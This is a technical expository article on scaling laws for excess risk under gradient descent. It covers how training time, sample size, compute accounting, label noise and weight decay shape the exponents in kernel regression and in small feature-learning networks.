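# How excess risk depends on training iterations and sample size under gradient descent in overparameterised networks

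## What is being scaled: excess risk, samples, iterations and compute

A neural scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, for how a trained model's error on new data falls as the number of training examples, the number of parameters or the amount of computation increases. Engineers use these laws to plan large training runs, and theorists try to derive them from the structure of the data and the learning algorithm. Many derivations assume that training continues until it reaches the minimum of its objective. Real training stops after a finite number of steps, so the error also depends on the number and size of those steps. This matters especially for overparameterised networks, which have enough parameters to fit their training examples exactly. Their predictions when training stops can be very different from those they would make if it continued indefinitely.

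### Excess risk and its three parts

Supervised learning starts from $n$ distinct training examples, each an input $x$ with a label $y$, which come independently from some unknown distribution. A network with $m$ parameters (its weights, written $\theta$) turns an input into a prediction $f(x)$, and a loss function $\ell$ scores the mismatch with $y$. The average score over the whole distribution is the population risk $L(f)$. The average over the examples in hand is the training loss,

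$$\hat L_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

and only this second average is available to a learning algorithm. Even a perfect predictor can have positive risk, because labels may be noisy. The lowest risk that any predictor could reach is the Bayes risk, $L^*$, and the excess risk $R$ is the expected population risk of the trained model minus $L^*$. If labels equal $f^*(x)$ plus random noise and the loss is squared error, then $L^*$ is the noise variance and the excess risk is the mean squared distance between $f$ and $f^*$.

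Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess risk by inserting two intermediate predictors. Let $f_{\rm best}$ be the best predictor the model can represent, $f_{\min}$ the one that minimises the training loss, and $f_{\rm stop}$ the one in hand when training stops. Then

$$R=\underbrace{L(f_{\rm best})-L^*}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[L(f_{\min})-L(f_{\rm best})]}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[L(f_{\rm stop})-L(f_{\min})]}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

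A wider network can represent more functions, so approximation error falls as the width $m$ grows. Estimation error arises because training uses $n$ examples instead of the whole distribution, and it normally falls as $n$ grows. Optimisation error depends on the number of gradient updates, $T$. An overparameterised model has many exact fits to the training data, and $f_{\min}$ then means the one that training would approach as $T \to \infty$. For linear regression starting from zero weights, this is the one with the smallest weight norm (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*).

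The optimisation term in this identity can be negative. The predictor $f_{\min}$ minimises training loss but need not minimise population risk, so a model that stops short of it may have lower population risk. Early stopping helps exactly when this happens. Much of the literature defines optimisation error differently. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap in *training* loss between the stopped model and the minimum, which is never negative. Adding this gap to the approximation error and a worst-case statistical term gives an upper bound on the excess risk. For a fixed class of networks, more training can only improve this bound. The bound is valid, but it cannot show a benefit from stopping early, and its exponent need not match that of the risk itself. Jiao and colleagues also note that analyses organised around a class of functions often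 assume exact minimisation, which sets the optimisation error to zero.

### Reading an exponent off a plot

A power law for the excess risk $R$ in the sample size $n$ has the form $R=c\,n^{-p}$, where $p$ is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives $\log R=\log c-p\log n$, so on a plot with logarithmic axes the law is a straight line with slope $-p$. If the excess risk is 0.08 with 1,000 examples and 0.02 with 16,000, the risk falls by a factor of 4 while the sample size grows by a factor of 16, so $p=\log 4/\log 16=1/2$.

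The calculation works only on the excess risk. Measured test losses include an irreducible floor, which Lavie and colleagues write as an added constant $\mathcal L_\infty$. With a floor of 0.02 in the example above, the measured losses would be 0.10 and 0.04, and the same calculation would give an exponent of 0.33. If an experimenter has to estimate the floor, any error in that estimate will also cause an error in the exponent.

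The exponent with which risk falls depends on which resource is scarce. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, derived the exponents for a linear model on random features of the input. They depend on the spectrum exponent $b$ and the task exponent $a$. Along the $j$-th principal direction, the variance of the data falls as $j^{-b}$ and the target's power falls as $j^{-a}$. The risk falls as $\tau^{-(a-1)/b}$ when only training time $\tau$ (the step size times the number of updates) is scarce, as $n^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)}$ when only examples are scarce, and as $m^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)}$ when only parameters are scarce.

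Take $a=2$ and $b=2$, so that the exponents are 1/2 for time and 1 for both examples and parameters. As a rough picture, with every constant equal to 1 and no label noise, add the three terms:

$$R\approx \tau^{-1/2}+n^{-1}+m^{-1}.$$

The table shows two runs with 1,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, and the effect of doubling each resource in turn.

| Training time $\tau$ | Excess risk | With $\tau$ doubled | With $n$ doubled | With $m$ doubled |
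|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10110 | 0.07181 | 0.10060 | 0.10105 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00120 | 0.00117 | 0.00070 | 0.00115 |

The short run is compute-limited: its time term is 0.1, a hundred times the sample term, so doubling the data lowers the risk by only half a percent. The long run is sample-limited, and doubling the data lowers the risk by over 40 percent. Bottou and Bousquet drew the same distinction between "small-scale" problems, which are limited by the number of examples, and "large-scale" problems, which are limited by computing time. By their definition, even a problem with a modest dataset is large-scale if computing time is the tighter limit.

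The time and sample terms are equal when $\tau=n^2$, which is a million in this example. The plot bends near this crossover, and at $\tau=10^6$ its slope against time is about $-0.24$, between the time exponent and zero. A line fitted through a few nearby points would therefore give an exponent that doesn't describe the scaling with any single resource. The parameter term has the same exponent as the sample term, so it stays smaller whenever $m$ exceeds $n$. In this model, excess risk in overparameterised networks is therefore limited mainly by samples or training time.

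### Steps, step size and training time

Gradient descent lowers the training loss by repeatedly moving the weights a short way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\hat L_n(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. The number of updates alone tells little about how far training has gone. Consider a single weight with loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, so that each update multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, a thousand steps of size 0.1 shrink the weight to 0.3677 of its starting value. Ten thousand steps of size 0.01 shrink it to 0.3679. The tenfold difference in $T$ hardly matters because $\eta T$ is 100 in both runs.

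The product $\tau=\eta T$ is the training time. As the step size goes to zero with $\tau$ held fixed, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, $d\theta/d\tau=-\nabla\hat L_n(\theta)$. In the one-weight example the flow gives $e^{-\lambda\tau}=e^{-1}\approx0.3679$. Gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme, applied to this equation, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that the two stay uniformly close for small enough steps. Theorists mostly work with the flow because its equations are easier to solve.

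Rescaling time can make gradient flow look faster without changing the amount of computation, so speeds are comparable only in discrete steps, as *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021) makes explicit. Stability limits how much training time each step can cover. On a quadratic loss whose largest curvature is $\lambda_{\max}$, gradient descent converges only if the step size satisfies $\eta<2/\lambda_{\max}$, so reaching training time $\tau$ takes more than $\tau\lambda_{\max}/2$ updates. In deep networks, the curvature changes during training. Lavie and colleagues describe how the largest curvature often rises until it hovers around $2/\eta$, and in that regime gradient flow approximates the discrete steps less reliably.

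If the step size is constant and does not depend on $n$ or $m$, the exponent in $T$ equals the exponent in $\tau$. A changing step size makes the two exponents differ. In *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026), each update divides the gradient by its own size, so the effective step grows as the gradient shrinks. The model follows the same path as under ordinary gradient flow but in fewer steps. A power law in $\tau$ therefore becomes a steeper power law in $T$ or, for some tasks, exponential decay.

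The exponent of $n$ in a scaling law also depends on whether the loss is averaged or summed over examples. The summed loss is $n$ times the average, and *When Does Learning Renormalize?* (2025) proves that multiplying a loss by a constant $c$ makes gradient flow run $c$ times faster along the same path. A flow on the summed loss therefore takes time $t_{\rm sum}=\tau/n$ to reach the point that a flow on the averaged loss reaches after time $\tau$. A compute-limited law $R\propto\tau^{-1/2}$, which does not depend on $n$, becomes $R\propto n^{-1/2}\,t_{\rm sum}^{-1/2}$ in summed time, so more data appears to help. Likewise, a best stopping time that grows as $n^{1/2}$ under averaging shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ under summing.

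The number of updates $T$ is the same whether the loss is summed or averaged, because summing multiplies the curvature by $n$ and so divides the largest stable step by $n$. Bordelon and colleagues average the loss, while *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) minimises a summed loss plus weight decay, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of the weights. Dividing that objective by $n$ changes the penalty's coefficient to $\lambda/n$, so weight-decay values need converting between conventions, just as times do. All times below use the averaged loss.

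### Counting compute

The cost of processing one example, forward and backward through the network, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters $m$. Full-batch gradient descent processes every example at every update, so each update costs about $nm$ and a run costs $nmT$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random subset of $B$ examples, called a batch, at a cost of $Bm$ per update. One pass through the dataset is an epoch. Since $E$ epochs process $nE$ examples and $T$ updates process $BT$, the two counts must agree:

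$$nE=BT,\qquad \text{compute}\propto m\,nE=m\,BT.$$

Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) use this accounting for language models in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. With a million examples, batches of 100 and five epochs, training takes 50,000 updates. Full-batch descent is the case $B=n$, where every update is an epoch. One-pass SGD, also called online SGD, is the case $E=1$, where each example appears once. The compute for the whole run is then $nm$, and $T$ cannot grow unless $n$ grows with it. This is why fits for language models, such as the Chinchilla-type rules for dividing a training budget between parameters and data, need no separate term for training time.

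Full-batch descent and SGD use different amounts of compute per update, so the same exponents give different scaling laws for compute. With the exponents from the numerical example (1/2 for time and 1 for examples), a constant step size, and $m$ fixed and large enough not to matter, full-batch descent needs about $1/\varepsilon$ examples and $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates to bring the excess risk down to $\varepsilon$. Its compute $C$ therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, so $R\propto C^{-1/3}$. One-pass SGD also needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, if gradient noise does not dominate, but each update uses a fixed amount of compute, so $R\propto C^{-1/2}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a batch size of one, SGD processes 10,000 distinct examples once each, while full-batch descent processes 100 examples 10,000 times each, or a million in total. Which method is better depends on whether data or compute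 is scarcer. Maleki and colleagues think language modelling is moving towards the data-limited regime, where repeated epochs become unavoidable.

Bottou and Bousquet found a similar split under classical assumptions, for a fixed family of linear models with a convex loss and curvature bounded away from zero near the optimum. The time full-batch descent needs to reach an excess error $\varepsilon$ (above a multiple of the approximation error) grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}$, up to logarithms, where $\alpha$ lies between 1/2 and 1 and describes how fast the estimation error falls with data. For SGD the time grows as $1/\varepsilon$ whatever $\alpha$ is. With $\alpha=1/2$, halving the error takes four times the compute with full-batch descent and twice the compute with SGD. Although SGD is the worse optimiser, it gives the lower test error for a given compute budget. These rates do not carry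 over directly to overparameterised models because they rely on a positive minimum curvature. With such a minimum, full-batch descent needs only about $\log(1/\rho)$ updates to come within $\rho$ of the lowest training loss. When the curvature falls towards zero along a long tail of directions, as it does under a power-law spectrum, no such minimum exists, and the training loss approaches its lowest value only as a power law in training time.

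Papers also differ in what they count as compute. Bordelon and colleagues define it as model size times the number of steps, and so does *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), where the best achievable compute exponent depends on how hard the task is. This definition treats the number of examples per step as constant. If $m$ must grow as $1/\varepsilon$ in the numerical example, compute grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ and the compute exponent is 1/3. Counting the $n$ examples that full-batch gradient descent uses at each step would lower the exponent to 1/4. A compute exponent therefore means little unless the paper states the algorithm and how it counts compute.

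### What replaces a law in sample size alone

Defilippis and colleagues describe in detail how the excess risk of two kinds of small network depends on $n$ and on weight decay. Their results concern the minimiser of the training objective, and they do not analyse the learning dynamics, arguing that overparameterisation makes the objective easy to optimise. This guarantees that gradient descent eventually reaches the minimum, but it leaves open how many updates that takes and whether the number grows too quickly with $n$ for a realistic run to get there.

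For a finite run, the law needs at least one more term. *Metric-Dependent Scaling Laws for Sketched Multiclass Softmax Regression* (2026) contains a recent example for a linear classifier that gradient descent trains for $T$ steps on $n$ examples, with an excess risk of order

$$H_T^{-q}+\frac{k_T}{n}.$$

Both $H_T$ and $k_T$ grow during training, so $H_T^{-q}$, the error from what the model has yet to learn, falls, while $k_T/n$, the error from fitting a finite sample, rises. $k_T$ grows because a longer run fits more directions of the data, including some in which $n$ examples provide little information about the target.

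A sample-size exponent therefore depends on how $T$ varies with $n$. If $T$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the $k_T/n$ term vanishes, the risk levels off at $H_T^{-q}$, and the exponent in $n$ is eventually zero. Only more updates would then lower the risk. If $T$ grows too fast, $k_T/n$ dominates the risk, and stopping sooner would have lowered it. The best stopping time $\tau^*$ lies between these extremes and depends on $n$. Stopping at $\tau^*$ for each $n$ gives an exponent that may equal the one for the trained minimum, in which case early stopping changes only the constant in front, or may be larger. Which case holds depends on the label noise, the exponents $a$ and $b$, any weight decay in the objective, and whether the network's features change during training.

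## Predictions from sample size alone, with training run to its minimum

With unlimited updates, gradient descent reaches the minimiser of its objective, and the excess risk depends only on the number of examples, the size of the model and the strength of any penalty on the weights. Theorists solved this case first, and the laws for finite runs should reduce to it as training time grows. Even in this case, a measured sample exponent can be misleading, because label noise and the choice of penalty change it while the data and the target stay the same.

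### Kernel regression and its two exponents

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. Very wide networks whose internal representation stays nearly fixed during training behave this way. The same predictor is also a linear model on a long, often infinite, list of features $e_1,e_2,\dots$, the kernel's eigenfunctions under the data distribution. Each feature has an eigenvalue $\mu_j$, which measures how much of the kernel's variance lies along it. Kernel ridge regression minimises

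$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-f(x_i))^2+\lambda\sum_j \frac{f_j^2}{\mu_j},$$

where $f_j$ is the coefficient of $f$ on $e_j$. The penalty weighs most on directions with small eigenvalues, so the predictor fits the high-variance directions first.

The spectrum and task exponents are defined as before, with $\mu_j\propto j^{-b}$ and the target's squared coefficients falling as $j^{-a}$, but now $b>1$. Statisticians call these two assumptions the capacity condition and the source condition. *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, by Caponnetto and De Vito, uses a slightly more general form, in which the eigenvalues need only stay between two constant multiples of $j^{-b}$, and a parameter $c$ between 1 and 2 measures the regularity of the target. In the notation used here, $c=(a-1)/b$, so their theorem covers tasks with $a-1$ between $b$ and $2b$.

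With noisy labels, a short calculation gives the exponent. Ridge regression multiplies the $j$-th coefficient by roughly $\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$, which is close to 1 when $\mu_j$ is well above $\lambda$ and close to 0 when it is well below. The predictor therefore keeps about $k=\lambda^{-1/b}$ directions. The target's power in the discarded directions is $\sum_{j>k}j^{-a}$, which is of order $k^{-(a-1)}$. Each kept direction also picks up an error of about $\sigma^2/n$ from label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Adding the two gives

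$$R\approx k^{-(a-1)}+\frac{\sigma^2 k}{n}.$$

The sum is smallest when $k\propto n^{1/a}$, which corresponds to $\lambda\propto n^{-b/a}$, and the risk is then of order $n^{-(a-1)/a}$. With $a=2$ and 10,000 examples, the best predictor keeps on the order of 100 directions. Caponnetto and De Vito proved that ridge regression reaches this rate and no algorithm can do better over the whole class of problems that meet the two conditions. At $c=1$ their upper bound has an extra logarithm. They call the count of kept directions, $\sum_j\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$, the effective dimension.

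Without noise, keeping more directions does not increase the risk. The $n$ examples then determine about $n$ directions, and the risk falls as $n^{-(a-1)}$, faster than with noise. The exponent cannot exceed $2b$, because the directions that $n$ examples cannot resolve act on the others like a built-in ridge penalty of size $n^{-b}$. This penalty shrinks even the leading coefficient by a relative amount of order $n^{-b}$, which adds a squared error of order $n^{-2b}$. For very easy targets, this error is the larger term. The noiseless exponent is therefore $\min(a-1,\,2b)$, as Bordelon and colleagues found for the sample-limited regime. With noise, $2b$ also replaces $a-1$ in the formula whenever it is smaller.

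### The crossover from noiseless to noisy

For some years the literature contained both exponents, with no agreed explanation for the difference. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) traced it to label noise in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*. They analysed ridge regression on Gaussian features with exact power laws, let the penalty shrink as $\lambda=n^{-\ell}$, and found that a single learning curve can follow one exponent and then the other. Another explanation had been that the older theorems described the worst case and the newer calculations a typical case, but the worst-case and typical-case exponents agree when the noise and penalty are the same.

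For $a=b=2$, the exponents in the running example, their formulas give the following.

| Penalty | Sample exponent while noise is negligible | Sample exponent once noise dominates |
|---|---|---|
| None, or $\lambda\propto n^{-2}$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\lambda\propto n^{-3/2}$ | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| $\lambda\propto n^{-1}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $\lambda\propto n^{-1/2}$ | 1/4 | 1/4 (noise never dominates) |

The same target and data can thus produce a sample exponent anywhere between 0 and 1. In the first row the model fits its training labels exactly, including the noise. With few examples this does little harm, because the model absorbs the noise in low-variance directions that hardly affect predictions. Once the target's unlearned power falls below the noise variance, the excess risk levels off at a value proportional to $\sigma^2$. The third row uses the tuned penalty $n^{-b/a}$. With it, excess risk falls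 more slowly at first than with no penalty, but ends up lower as the number of examples grows.

The best achievable exponent changes from its noiseless value, $\min(a-1,2b)$, to its noisy value over a range of sample sizes that depends on the noise. For $a=b=2$, the change comes at around $1/\sigma^2$ examples, which is about 100 if the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and about 10,000 if it is 0.01. For the easier target $a=3$, with noise of 0.01, the noiseless exponent holds at sample sizes well below 100 and the noisy one at sizes well above 10,000, while in between the slope matches neither. If labels are nearly clean, an experiment may never reach the noisy exponent.

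Cui and colleagues also checked the exponents on real data. They estimated $a$ and $b$ from the kernel matrix and the labels, without using the learning curves, and then added Gaussian noise to the labels. For classifying handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) as odd or even with a polynomial kernel, the estimates imply an exponent of 0.36 without noise and 0.26 with noise and a tuned penalty. For predicting the critical temperature of superconductors, they are 0.25 and 0.20. The measured curves agree well with the predicted slopes, and on images of clothing a single unpenalised curve shows both the decay and the plateau. The test is weaker with a tuned penalty, because the two slopes are too close to distinguish in the superconductor data and the clothing data stay in the noiseless regime.

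All of these predictions assume power laws. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, derived such laws for polynomial kernels on Gaussian inputs whose covariance follows a power law, and showed that the kernel's spectrum inherits the data's decay. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, worked out the learning curves. If the input variances fall faster than $1/j$ and the target's power falls fast enough, the bias (the error that remains without noise) decays at the classical rate. If the target's power falls too slowly, each polynomial degree of the target is learned abruptly. If the input variances fall more slowly than $1/j$, the kernel's spectrum has gaps and no single $b$ describes it, so smooth sample exponents need strongly uneven input variances. In the extreme case of inputs with no preferred direction, the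 curve is a staircase, and learning the degree-$m$ part of the target takes on the order of $d^m$ examples in $d$ dimensions.

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, apply the noisy exponent to transformers. They assume that the transformer's kernel has a power-law spectrum and that SGD stopped early acts as a ridge penalty. The eigenvalue decay they state is inconsistent with the effective dimension they use. The assumption about early stopping has some basis for kernels, where Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, derived stopping rules for gradient descent that regularise in place of a penalty.

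### Two networks that select features

In kernel regression, the kernel and the data determine before training the order in which directions are learned. A network that learns features can change this order. Defilippis and colleagues analysed the minimiser for two small networks of this kind, on Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction. The labels come from a target network of the same type, with added Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$.

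The first is a diagonal network, $f(x)=\sum_i a_iw_ix_i/\sqrt d$, in which each input coordinate passes through two weights in sequence. It can represent only linear functions, with effective weights $\theta_i=a_iw_i$, but weight decay penalises $a_i$ and $w_i$ separately. Since $a_i^2+w_i^2\ge 2|a_iw_i|$, with equality when the factors have equal size, the smallest penalty for a given $\theta_i$ is $2|\theta_i|$. Minimising the loss plus weight decay is therefore equivalent to linear regression with a penalty on the sum of absolute values $|\theta_i|$. This is the LASSO, a standard statistical method that sets small coefficients exactly to zero.

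The second is a two-layer network with squared activations, at least as many hidden units as input dimensions ($m\ge d$), and output weights fixed at one. Its output depends on the hidden weights $W$ only through the matrix $S\propto W^\top W$, and the squared size of $W$ is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of $S$. Weight decay on $W$ therefore penalises that sum, which favours low-rank matrices in the same way that the LASSO favours sparse coefficients. Training becomes low-rank matrix estimation, a convex problem in $S$.

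In both networks the target's features have strengths $s_j\propto j^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma>1/2$. A feature is a single coordinate in the diagonal network and an eigenvector of the target matrix in the quadratic one. An eigenvector has $d$ entries to estimate, so the quadratic network needs about $d$ times as much data per feature. Defilippis and colleagues therefore define the effective sample size

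$$n_{\rm eff}=\begin{cases} n & \text{diagonal network}\\ n/d & \text{quadratic network,}\end{cases}$$

and with it one set of rates describes both networks, apart from one term and some logarithms.

### Which features stand out from the noise

The learned weights have a simple form. The minimiser behaves as if it had observed the target's weights with random noise added, then moved every value towards zero by a fixed amount and set to zero whatever would have crossed it. For the quadratic network, the added noise is a random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues fill an interval around zero, called the bulk. A target feature produces its own eigenvalue outside the bulk, an outlier, only if it is stronger than the noise level. In units where the strongest feature has strength 1, the noise level is about $\sqrt{\Delta/(4n_{\rm eff})}$, so the number of features that stand out is

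$$K\approx\left(\frac{4n_{\rm eff}}{\Delta}\right)^{1/(2\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, about 20 features stand out from the bulk at an effective sample size of 50, and about 40 at 200. The excess risk then has three sources: the power of the features hidden in the bulk, the noise that the network has learned (the part of the bulk that remains after the shift), and the distortion of the features that stand out.

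The table gives the rates with noisy labels. The weight decay $\lambda$ is the coefficient in the LASSO or matrix problem with a summed loss, and $n_\times$ is the sample size at which learned noise overtakes hidden features.

| Weight decay | Effective sample size | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, $\lambda\ll\sqrt{n_{\rm eff}/d}$ | up to about 1 | constant |
| | $1\ll n_{\rm eff}\ll n_\times$ | $n_{\rm eff}^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}$ |
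| | $n_\times\ll n_{\rm eff}\ll d$ | rising: $(n_{\rm eff}/d)^{2/5}$ (quadratic), $1/\log(d/n_{\rm eff})$ (diagonal) |
| | about $d$ | peak of order $\lambda^{-2/3}$ |
| | $n_{\rm eff}\gg d$ | $d/n_{\rm eff}$ |
| Strong, $\lambda\gg\sqrt{n_{\rm eff}/d}$ | $n_{\rm eff}\ll\lambda\sqrt d$ | constant |
| | $\lambda\sqrt d\ll n_{\rm eff}\ll\lambda d^{\gamma+1/2}$ | $(\lambda\sqrt d/n_{\rm eff})^{2-1/\gamma}$ |
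| | $n_{\rm eff}\gg\lambda d^{\gamma+1/2}$ | $(\lambda d/n_{\rm eff})^2$ |

When weight decay is fixed and weak and the dataset grows, the risk starts on a plateau at the target's full power, because no feature exceeds the noise. Features then emerge one after another, strongest first. Once $K$ features have emerged, the hidden ones have total power $\sum_{j>K}j^{-2\gamma}\propto K^{1-2\gamma}$, and substituting $K\propto n_{\rm eff}^{1/(2\gamma)}$ gives the decay exponent $1-1/(2\gamma)$. The network already fits noise in this phase, but harmlessly, because the minimiser has the smallest total eigenvalue among the many networks that fit the data almost perfectly, which leaves nearly all of the bulk at zero.

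As $n_{\rm eff}$ approaches $d$, fitting the noisy labels takes more nonzero eigenvalues, and a growing share of the bulk enters the network. The number of outliers keeps growing and the bulk narrows, but the total power of the learned noise rises and eventually exceeds that of the hidden features. For the quadratic network this happens at $n_\times=d^{4\gamma/(14\gamma-5)}$, which is $d^{4/9}$ for $\gamma=1$. Beyond this point, more data makes the model worse. The quadratic network performs worst at $n=d^2/4$, where weights large enough to match the noisy labels fill a wide bulk. The excess risk at this peak grows without limit as weight decay goes to zero.

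Well beyond the peak, no quadratic network can fit the noisy labels exactly, however many hidden units it has, because its output depends only on the $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries of $S$. Additional examples then average out the noise, and the risk falls as $d/n_{\rm eff}$. The exponent is 1 whether or not all the features have emerged from the bulk, but this rate is the best possible only once they have, which requires $n_{\rm eff}\gg d^{2\gamma}$.

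Strong weight decay removes the bulk entirely and some of the features as well. With too few examples, all the weights are zero. With more, about $(4n_{\rm eff}/(\lambda\sqrt d))^{1/\gamma}$ features survive, and the power of the lost features makes the risk fall with exponent $2-1/\gamma$ in $n_{\rm eff}$. This is twice the exponent for weak decay, but the risk is higher. The slope is steep because the penalty is excessive and its effect weakens as data accumulates. For example, with $\gamma=1$, $d=100$, $\lambda=10$ and all constants equal to 1, the strongly regularised risk at $n_{\rm eff}=1{,}000$ is 0.1, while a tuned network reaches about 0.03. The two risks become equal only at $n_{\rm eff}=10{,}000$.

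Tuning $\lambda$ places the cutoff at the edge of the bulk, where it removes the noise and as few features as possible. This requires $\lambda$ of order $\sqrt{n_{\rm eff}/d}$, so under an averaged loss the penalty shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ at fixed $d$. The rise and the peak in the risk then disappear. The risk follows $n_{\rm eff}^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}$ up to $n_{\rm eff}\approx d^{2\gamma}$ and $d/n_{\rm eff}$ afterwards, and both match the rate of the best possible estimator (up to logarithms for the diagonal network). Between $n_\times$ and $d^{2\gamma}$ the penalty has to be close to this value, and weight decay just below the threshold fits noise again and raises the risk sharply. Below $n_\times$ any weaker penalty achieves the same exponent.

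The tuned exponent has the same form as the kernel's. A feature of strength $j^{-\gamma}$ has power $j^{-2\gamma}$, and setting $a=2\gamma$ turns $(a-1)/a$ into $1-1/(2\gamma)$. The noiseless exponents also match, since Defilippis and colleagues find $2\gamma-1=a-1$ for $n_{\rm eff}\ll d$. Feature learning changes the kind of data on which these exponents hold. Ridge regression needs data whose variances already rank the directions. On the unranked inputs used here, its excess risk stays near its starting value until $n_{\rm eff}$ is of order $d$, whereas the networks learn the strong features without that ranking and improve long before then.

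### How much of this is proved

The diagonal network maps exactly to the LASSO, and the quadratic network to a matrix problem. In the matrix problem, Defilippis and colleagues replace the products of inputs with Gaussian matrices, relying on earlier universality results. They obtain the risk from approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose fixed point is the minimiser, and from state evolution, a few scalar equations that track the algorithm's error. State evolution is proven when $n_{\rm eff}$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio at constant weight decay.

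The scaling laws concern other limits. The decay phase has $n_{\rm eff}\ll d$, the last phase has $n_{\rm eff}\gg d$, and the tuned penalty changes with both. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture, separately for each network, that the equations stay accurate in these limits with a vanishing relative error. All the rates in the table depend on this. Cui and colleagues set a good precedent when they took the same kind of step for ridge regression. They acknowledged that it was not fully justified, and others later proved it. Proven convergence rates for state evolution in the LASSO also suggest that the equations stay accurate, but the matrix case has less support.

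Defilippis and colleagues also tested the predictions numerically by training both networks at $d=100$, 200, 400 and 800 with noise variance 0.5 and weight decays of $1/d$, 1 and $\sqrt d$. The measured risks follow the state-evolution curves closely, including their constants, across the whole range of sample sizes, and the eigenvalue histograms match the predicted bulk and outliers. The first theoretical curves for the quadratic network neglected some terms from the outliers and did not match the experiments, so they instead evaluated the equations by sampling finite-size random matrices. The agreement is good evidence for the equations but weaker evidence for the exponents, which require widely separated scales. At $d=800$ the quadratic network's peak lies at $n_{\rm eff}=200$, so with weak decay the plateau's end, the power-law decline and the rise all have to fit into roughly two orders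 of magnitude.

### Whether training finds the minimiser

Every exponent so far rests on the assumption that training reaches the minimiser. For the quadratic network, the easy-landscape argument strongly supports this assumption because the problem is convex in $S$, but it does not bound the number of updates needed.

Their simulations do not resolve the question either, because they used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients and uses it to choose its steps. It usually converged to a precision of $10^{-8}$ within a few hundred iterations. Plain gradient descent does not correct for curvature and moves slowly along flat directions, so that count is weak evidence of how many iterations it would need.

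In the diagonal network trained on the averaged loss with weight decay, a weight that the data do not constrain decays as $e^{-\lambda\tau/n}$, so the penalty needs a training time of order $n/\lambda$ to act. At the interpolation peak with $d=n=800$ and $\lambda=1/d$, this is roughly 640,000. Before then, the network retains part of its initial values and has not reached the minimiser, unless the weights started very close to zero. The phase diagram is therefore least likely to describe a run of ordinary length in the corner with weak decay and $n_{\rm eff}$ near $d$. With larger $\lambda$ the penalty acts sooner, so it is safer to assume that training reaches the minimum.

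The only comparison with actual training dynamics is for the case without noise or weight decay, where the exponent $2\gamma-1$ agrees with an independent analysis of SGD on quadratic networks. Defilippis and colleagues offer no such comparison for the noisy case, where stopping early could matter most, and in their conclusion they list the compute scaling of gradient descent and SGD as future work.

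## Training time and sample size together in linear models

A linear model is the simplest setting in which excess risk depends on training time. With unlimited examples and parameters, gradient descent acts on each eigen-direction of the kernel separately, so a short calculation gives the exponent for training time. When either is finite, the directions interact, and the calculation instead uses a mean-field theory (a few equations for averaged quantities).

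### Learning one direction at a time

With unlimited examples and unlimited width, the training loss equals the population risk. Take the loss as half the squared error and start from zero weights. Under gradient flow, the error in the coefficient of the $j$-th eigenfunction shrinks at a rate equal to its eigenvalue $\mu_j$, so after training time $\tau$ a fraction $e^{-\mu_j\tau}$ of it remains. The risk adds up the squared errors. With $\mu_j=j^{-b}$ and target power $j^{-a}$,

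$$R(\tau)=\sum_{j\ge1} j^{-a}\,e^{-2\tau j^{-b}}.$$

The exponential is close to 0 when $2\tau j^{-b}$ is large and close to 1 when $2\tau j^{-b}$ is small, so the model has learned the directions up to about $j=\tau^{1/b}$ and little of the rest. The unlearned directions have total power of order $(\tau^{1/b})^{-(a-1)}$, which gives the time exponent $(a-1)/b$.

An integral gives the constant as well. As $j$ increases, the terms of the sum rise to a single peak and then fall, so the sum and the corresponding integral differ by at most the height of the peak. That height is of order $\tau^{-a/b}$, smaller than the risk by a factor of $\tau^{1/b}$. Substituting $t=2\tau x^{-b}$ in the integral gives

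$$R(\tau)\approx\int_1^\infty x^{-a}e^{-2\tau x^{-b}}dx=\frac{(2\tau)^{-p}}{b}\int_0^{2\tau}t^{\,p-1}e^{-t}\,dt\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\Gamma(p)}{b}\,(2\tau)^{-p},\qquad p=\frac{a-1}{b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function.

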